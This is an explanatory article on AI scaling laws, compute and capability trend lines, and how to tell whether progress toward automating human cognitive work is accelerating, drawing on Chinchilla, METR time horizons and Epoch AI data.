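# Scaling laws, AI trend lines, and whether progress is breaking towards the replacement of human cognitive work within 5 to 20 years

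## What the trend lines are and what would count as a break

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with trend lines. Some lines follow the money, computing power and text that developers put into an AI system. Others follow what the system can do, usually measured by its scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and that, with further training, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Several of these lines have stayed close to straight for years, and forecasters extend them to estimate when AI could do the work that people do with their minds. An upward bend would bring that date nearer, and a downward bend would push it back, possibly by years. Forecasters therefore need to recognise a bend when it happens, which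 is harder than it sounds.

### From money to paid work

The lines belong to one chain of cause and effect, and the chain gets weaker towards its far end.

It starts with money, which buys compute, the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a developer's spending buys. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of the time they were busy in order to convert its spending into operations. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue from AI products in turn pays for more compute.

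More compute and data lower a model's loss, its average error when it predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a predictable curve as the model, the dataset and the compute grow, as long as none of the three is too small relative to the others. An equation that describes such a curve is called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a large multiple of compute often lowers loss only modestly. It also warns against treating the law as a universal theorem, since different experimental set-ups give different slopes.

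A model with a lower loss tends to do better on tests, but developers can also raise scores by training the model further after its first round of training on text. They now do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This is how they make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. During 2025 the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes gains of this kind largely to something other than bigger training runs, so anyone tracking only the size of training runs would have missed them.

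The last step, from test scores to paid work, is the most doubtful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times are for newcomers with no background on the project, whereas employees have months or years of it. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't mark right or wrong.

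OpenAI designed GDPval to get closer to real work by testing models on realistic job tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. This could mean that the test leaves out much of what the jobs involve, or that firms need time to reorganise around a new tool, a delay that Bengio and colleagues also mention. The muted effects alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

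### Performance against inputs, performance against the calendar

A scaling law relates a model's performance, measured as loss, to inputs such as compute, while a time trend relates performance to the date. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which estimates one number per model from many tests, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. People often confuse the two, but a scaling law can continue to hold while progress over time slows, if developers increase compute more slowly.

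Whitfill and colleagues worked this out for the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come out of experiments, which themselves consume compute. Writing g for a yearly growth rate (strictly, the growth of the logarithm), the first assumption gives

g(horizon) = γ × [g(training compute) + g(algorithms)]

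where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from one per cent more training compute with the algorithms held fixed. The second assumption makes g(algorithms) settle at a constant multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow in step, the whole thing collapses to

g(horizon) = c × g(compute)

with c a constant. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the horizon halves as well, while the relation between compute and horizon stays exactly what it was.

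They checked whether γ is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. The relation was roughly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top, and they do not call the evidence decisive. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With the underlying law unchanged, this slowdown bends the time trend downward and delays 50% success on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033.

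The most important assumption is that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems start doing a good part of that labour, algorithms could improve faster on the same compute, and the time trend would bend upward. Something like this may have begun at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR examined the company's internal data in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that test scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. The finding covers what METR calls "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*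 (2026), and Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Still, it shows how a time trend could steepen without faster growth in training compute, as developers find better training methods and get more capability from each operation.

### Why a straight line can mean explosive growth

Many of these charts use a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, instead of adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore evenly spaced.

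A trend that is "straight on a log plot" is growing exponentially, which means it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. For example, a quantity that doubles every year goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a logarithmic axis each doubling covers the same height, so these points fall on a straight line. The steepness of the line gives the doubling time. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

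On a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, a line that curves upward shows faster than exponential growth. Even if the line flattens a little, the quantity plotted may still be increasing by more each year, in absolute terms, than ever before.

Growth can look steady on a logarithmic chart even when its rate is changing substantially, because the axis compresses large differences. Todd plots the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) on such a chart, and the line looks fairly straight. But revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, 8 in the first part of 2026.

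The choice of axis also settles what counts as "on trend" in the first place. Epoch AI's index looks roughly straight on a plain axis, in points per year, whereas the time horizon needs a logarithmic axis before it looks straight. (Scaling-law charts put both axes on a logarithmic scale, with compute along the bottom where a time trend has dates.)

### What a break looks like

A trend can break in three ways. In a level shift, performance jumps once and then keeps improving at the old rate. In a slope change, the rate moves to a new value and stays there. With steady curvature, the rate changes continuously, so the break has no single date.

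Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of performance and compared how well each predicted later data. The candidates included a straight line, a line with one breakpoint, and several curved ones, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line showed both a level shift and a slope two to three times as steep. Some of the curved candidates did nearly as well on individual measures, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

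Suppose an index stands at 150 and has been rising 15 points a year. From today, it could do one of four things: keep rising at 15 points a year; jump once by 5 points and then continue at the old rate; switch permanently to 30 points a year; or curve upward steadily, with the rate starting at 15 points a year and increasing by 15 each year.

| What happens | Index after 3 months | Index after 2 years | Yearly rate by then |
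|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 153.75 | 180 | 15 |
| One jump of 5 points | 158.75 | 185 | 15 |
| Change to 30 points a year | 157.5 | 210 | 30 |
| Steady curvature | about 154.2 | 210 | 45 |

After three months, the jump is 1.25 points ahead of the doubled rate, and after four months the two are level. An observer looking only at the latest score at that point couldn't tell a one-off gain from a doubling of the speed of progress. After two years, the doubled rate is 25 points ahead, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate. The curved path is even harder to detect early. At three months it is within half a point of the path with no break, but by two years it has caught up with the doubled rate and is rising faster.

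Real scores have error ranges, which make a break even harder to detect in its early months. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from about 133 to 138, so a gap of 1.25 points would fall within it. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index rose by roughly 8 points in two months in early 2026, and that the estimated new slope was either 1.9 or 4.3 times the old one, depending on which model marked the breakpoint.

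Long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to a constant factor, as Kwa and colleagues observe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. It is therefore worth waiting to find out whether a break is a one-time jump or a change in the doubling rate. For example, going from one-hour tasks to roughly thousand-hour tasks takes ten doublings, or 70 months at seven months each. A one-time doubling of the horizon would shorten that by seven months, while a drop in the doubling time to four months would shorten it by 30.

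Trends can also break downward in each of these ways, which people looking for acceleration tend to forget. The compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled is a downward change in slope. A steeper slope can also be temporary. A 2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that the recent fast growth in horizons will ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so cheaply.

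A trend can appear to speed up because the measurement has changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised METR's set of tasks, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates fell for some older models and rose for some recent ones, though the models themselves had not changed.

### What "replacing human work" means

We can't get a date from even a perfectly straight trend line until we define the level it has to reach. "Human-replaceable intelligence" here means AI that can do the cognitive work people are paid for, at comparable quality and cost, without a person involved. That definition is still broad, so it helps to divide it into successive levels.

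The lowest level that would count as a break is AI that automates AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI passes if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary, but the test is demanding. In farming, removing all the people would still cut output by 100%, however good the tractors are, because tractors can't plant a field on their own. Cotra distinguishes three stages. Adequacy is the first point at which machines can make any progress in a field unaided. At parity, losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess. METR's findings at Anthropic fall short of automated AI research, at least by Cotra's 25% test. Progress there has roughly doubled in speed, but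 mostly because AI assists researchers who remain in charge.

On the middle rung, AI does all the work that people do at a computer, from bookkeeping to legal drafting. This need not follow quickly from the first rung, because a system could run an AI laboratory and still handle insurance disputes unreliably. The accelerations Epoch AI found were in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

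The top rung is AI that does every cognitive job at lower cost than a person. Unlike the lower rungs, it includes the thinking parts of jobs done away from a desk, such as teaching a class or running a building site. It does not include physical labour. The lower rungs also set no limit on cost, which matters because employers have little reason to replace a good lawyer with a system that does equally good work but costs more.

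People often switch between these rungs in public arguments, usually under the name of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can replace most workers, "or at least most remote workers", which are two very different thresholds. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". When the writer Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition, Planned Obsolescence replied that the model did not, and asked for clearer milestones. Cotra thinks that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

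In a survey by the project AI Impacts, AI researchers gave very different dates for two similar milestones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the answers, which the project collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. Asked when every occupation would be automatable, they gave 2098. Only the first date falls within the next 20 years. Both questions include physical work, so neither matches a rung exactly, and it is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years to cover every occupation. The people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but they suspect that definitions and wording play a part.

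## How scaling laws predict a model's error from compute and data

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to decide beforehand how big to make it and how much text to train it on. Scaling laws let them base that decision on small training runs. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

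### Why the first two laws disagreed

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

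where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which allowed developers to predict an expensive model's loss from cheap ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best way to divide a compute budget C is to grow model size as C^0.73, which leaves data to grow only as C^0.27. Developers who followed this advice put most of their extra compute into larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

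In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they varied the model size at nine fixed levels of compute and found the size with the lowest loss at each. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the final losses. By these methods, the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.73.

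Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but took about as much compute to train. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. The result is convincing, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

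They blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule for every model, however long the run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the older result and then correct one suspected error after another.

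| Change to the method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Older method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising | 0.60 |
| Match the later fall in the learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule that Hoffmann's team suspected made little difference. Most of the gap came from undercounting the computation, and from warm-up periods and settings that put small models at a disadvantage.

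Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion largely by algebra. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. These make up much of a small model but almost none of a large one. When Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla equation and counted parameters Kaplan's way, over Kaplan's range of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Leaving out the embedding parameters had therefore made the extrapolation to large models badly wrong. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws appear even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the training rigorously, though it still advises care in extrapolating them.

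### The Chinchilla equation

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is called the reducible loss.

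Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published fit contradicted the rest of the paper. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the other two methods. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the equation.

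| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was wrong because their fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The same fault produced error ranges so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

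To find the best division of a budget, replace D in the equation by C/(6N). A larger N now shrinks the model penalty but raises the data penalty, because the same compute covers fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so N^α and D^β must grow at the same rate. Since the product ND must also grow in step with C, it follows that

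N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting either of these back into its penalty term gives the law for compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−s), with s = αβ/(α+β)

With the refitted exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, s is 0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, leaving about 66% of it. A hundred times the compute leaves 44%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

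For Chinchilla, the refitted equation gives a loss of about 1.97, which is the floor of 1.82 plus roughly 0.08 for each penalty. Loss is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and a loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.104, but it would cut the total loss by less than 3%, to 1.92. Even at the floor, the typical probability would be only 16%.

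### What the equation leaves out

The predicted loss falls by less than 3% with ten times the compute, but the equation doesn't predict how much that fall improves a model's performance on tasks. Gopher's size and data give a predicted loss of 2.00, only about 1% above Chinchilla's, yet Gopher scored 7.6 points lower on MMLU.

The equation also leaves out the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may do better with a smaller model trained for much longer, because each answer costs less. Scaling laws still predict well for models trained this way, according to research summarised in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026).

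The exponents depend on the kind of data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applied the same equation to a model trained on data from biological cells instead of text, and found α of about 0.81 and β of about 0.57. Those values give s = 0.33, so ten times the compute would leave 46% of the reducible loss instead of 66%.

Even for text, the Chinchilla equation may have slightly the wrong form. It adds the two penalties as if they were independent, whereas Kaplan's team had used an equation that linked them. *Skaling* (2026) restores a link by adding one exponent. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting models larger than those in the fit by about two thirds. For the runs furthest from those in the fit, the error hardly changed when the fit used the full grid of model and data sizes, but fell by more than 80% when it used only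 an L-shaped part of the grid. The choice of equation can therefore matter a great deal when predicting the next, much larger model, which is also far from the runs in the fit.

Finally, the Chinchilla runs never trained a model on the same text twice, so the equation doesn't cover repeated data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as fresh text would have. After that, each further pass helped less, and eventually extra compute spent on repetition stopped lowering the loss. A model might also lower its loss by memorising repeated text, which would make it look more capable than it is. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated text and on paraphrases, and on every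 test the scores fell on a single curve against loss, whichever method was used. These models are very small, though, and the result may not hold for large ones.

### From loss to test scores

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent examples. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the small models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

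One of their examples shows how easily people misread a flat line. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests, an argument that *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, will score 11%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a jump on the test. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, loss was improving while the scores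 were still flat. But they pointed out that abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right.

Multiple-choice scores are still all or nothing on each question, so Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used continuous measures instead. They tracked models' performance on MMLU and the similar test C-Eval during training, recording the probability each model gave to the right choice and the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, just as accuracy did, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some of the reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps reflect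 a real change inside the model.

A loss threshold helps forecasters somewhat, because the scaling law predicts when a model will reach a given loss. But they learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it.

Once a few models have begun to improve on a test, forecasters can try to predict later scores in two steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows a method from the developers of Llama 3. It predicts the loss on a test from model size and data, then converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off near the score from guessing at the bottom and near the highest score the models can reach at the top. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly, without predicting loss first. It finds that when the ratio of tokens to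 parameters is fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute on several popular tests.

These successes may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores, suitably transformed, closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with equal compute on different mixtures of text scored differently on common tests.

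In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network instead of choosing a formula. It learned from the records of publicly available models to predict later scores from earlier scores and the loss on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The network probably did better because the tasks varied. Some scores rose steadily with scale, others levelled off, and a few got worse. Loss can be predicted dependably, but forecasts for any single skill are much less reliable.

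### Compute spent after pre-training

The laws above describe pre-training, the first round of training on text. Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because researchers measure its results as a pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves, and a pass rate can't go above 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

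R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B here are not the A and B in the Chinchilla equation.) If B is 1, a model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. The next tenfold increase in compute adds another 8%.

They chose this curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law. Its parameters separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the study used over 400,000 GPU hours and that model size made the largest difference. A large model overtook one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

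The weak point is the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a simpler law fits just as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the gain per unit of the logarithm. Under this law every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, with no ceiling in sight. Both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in the data on average. Both also predicted results in mathematics reliably up to twice the compute of the fitted runs, but were less accurate for coding and planning. A factor of two is very little next to the many orders of magnitude that pre-training laws cover. Since the two curves nearly coincide early on and then part, early results can't show how much further reinforcement learning will take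 a model.

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. With repeated attempts, simple probability can produce a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability q at each independent attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, which falls exponentially. But a test contains both easy and hard problems. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the test, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law. It falls from 50% after one attempt to 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. Real tests have some other spread of difficulty, so the exponent will differ, and the unsolved share can't fall below the share of problems the model can never solve. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out the right one, such as a program that checks the answer.

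Compute used to answer questions can't always replace compute used in training. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. The threshold was similar for sampling several answers and taking the most common one. The costs also differ, because a developer pays for training once but pays for answering every question.

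### What a break in a scaling law would look like

With compute divided in the best way, the Chinchilla equation shortens to

L = E + K/C^s

where K is a constant. A break in the law would mean a change in K, in s or in E.

A lower K produces a level shift, cutting the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. A new training method that cuts K by 20% reduces loss as much as using about 3.5 times more compute would, whatever the model's size. A higher s produces a slope change, and its advantage grows as compute increases. The table compares a 20% cut in K with a rise in s from 0.178 to 0.22. It shows the share of today's reducible loss that remains and, in brackets, how many times more compute it would take to match that under the old law.

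| Compute, relative to today | Old law | K lower by 20% | s raised to 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 66% | 53% (3.5 times) | 60% (1.7 times) |
| 100 times | 44% | 35% (3.5 times) | 36% (2.9 times) |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 23% (3.5 times) | 22% (5.0 times) |

The better exponent overtakes the better constant only after compute has grown about 200-fold.

Developers who switched from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's improved the exponent relating their loss to compute. Under Kaplan's rule, data grows only as C^0.27, so the data penalty in the refitted equation shrinks as C^−0.10 and eventually dominates. Each tenfold increase in compute would then remove only about 20% of the reducible loss, instead of 34%. Hoffmann's team obtained the better exponent by dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and data, using the same kind of model.

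Some apparent changes in the exponent come from how the curve is fitted. Kaplan's team reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, which looks far slower than an exponent of 0.178 would give, but their equation had no floor, so their exponent described the total loss. Pearce and Song generated data from the Chinchilla equation over the older range of model sizes, fitted a curve without a floor, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the difference between the published exponents therefore came from the form of the equation, the range of sizes and the way of counting compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the excess loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the floor has been subtracted. Besiroglu's team put the standard error of the floor, E, at 0.03 nats, more than half of the 0.053 nats by which ten times the compute would reduce Chinchilla's loss.

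A lower floor is the hardest change to demonstrate. If E is the unpredictability of the text, no training method can reduce it for that text, and a model trained on cleaner or more repetitive text may reach a lower loss without being more capable. Developers can also hit a temporary floor by holding one input fixed. At 300 billion tokens, the usual amount before Chinchilla, the data penalty is 0.13 nats, so a model of any size would have had a loss of at least about 1.95. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens lowered that limit to 1.89. Lowering it further takes much more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute.

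## How fast compute, data and efficiency grow, and what limits them

Scaling laws give a model's loss for a given amount of compute and text. To predict when models will reach that loss, forecasters also need to know how fast developers can add compute and text, and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed. Outsiders can measure some of this fairly well, such as chip sales, but they mostly have to guess how much compute went into the newest models.

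### Training compute

The compute that goes into the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year. The match with the observed growth is partly luck, because the two rates cover different periods, but spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

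Some of the extra spending goes towards longer training runs, but runs can't keep lengthening for long. Epoch AI finds that the length of the leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and projects that it will reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster to compensate, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

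The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10^27. Nobody outside the companies can say whether any run was that large, because data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025.

OpenAI had already left the trend by then. Each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to keep this up. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much on pre-training as on the training that followed, for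 example $200 million and $2 million. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training followed by the same $2 million of further training could give equal performance. This tenfold saving on pre-training is rough and varies from test to test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, time and suitable training problems than it had, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

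One flagship model with a smaller training run is therefore weak evidence of a break. A better test is the largest run from any developer by July 2027. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, that run would use about 1.3 × 10^28 operations, compared with only 2 × 10^27 if compute doubles each year. The gap is wide enough that even an estimate with a large error could distinguish the two rates, provided outsiders can estimate the run's size at all.

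### Spending, chips and power

The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected. If that trend continues, they will spend $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

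Spending on chips is growing about 70% a year and their performance per dollar 49% a year, so new computing capacity should grow about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has in fact grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive.

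Frontier developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would grow to about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. By then they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's capital spending would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

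Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. That would cover two years of compute at the current rate of spending, but just under one if spending keeps quadrupling each year.

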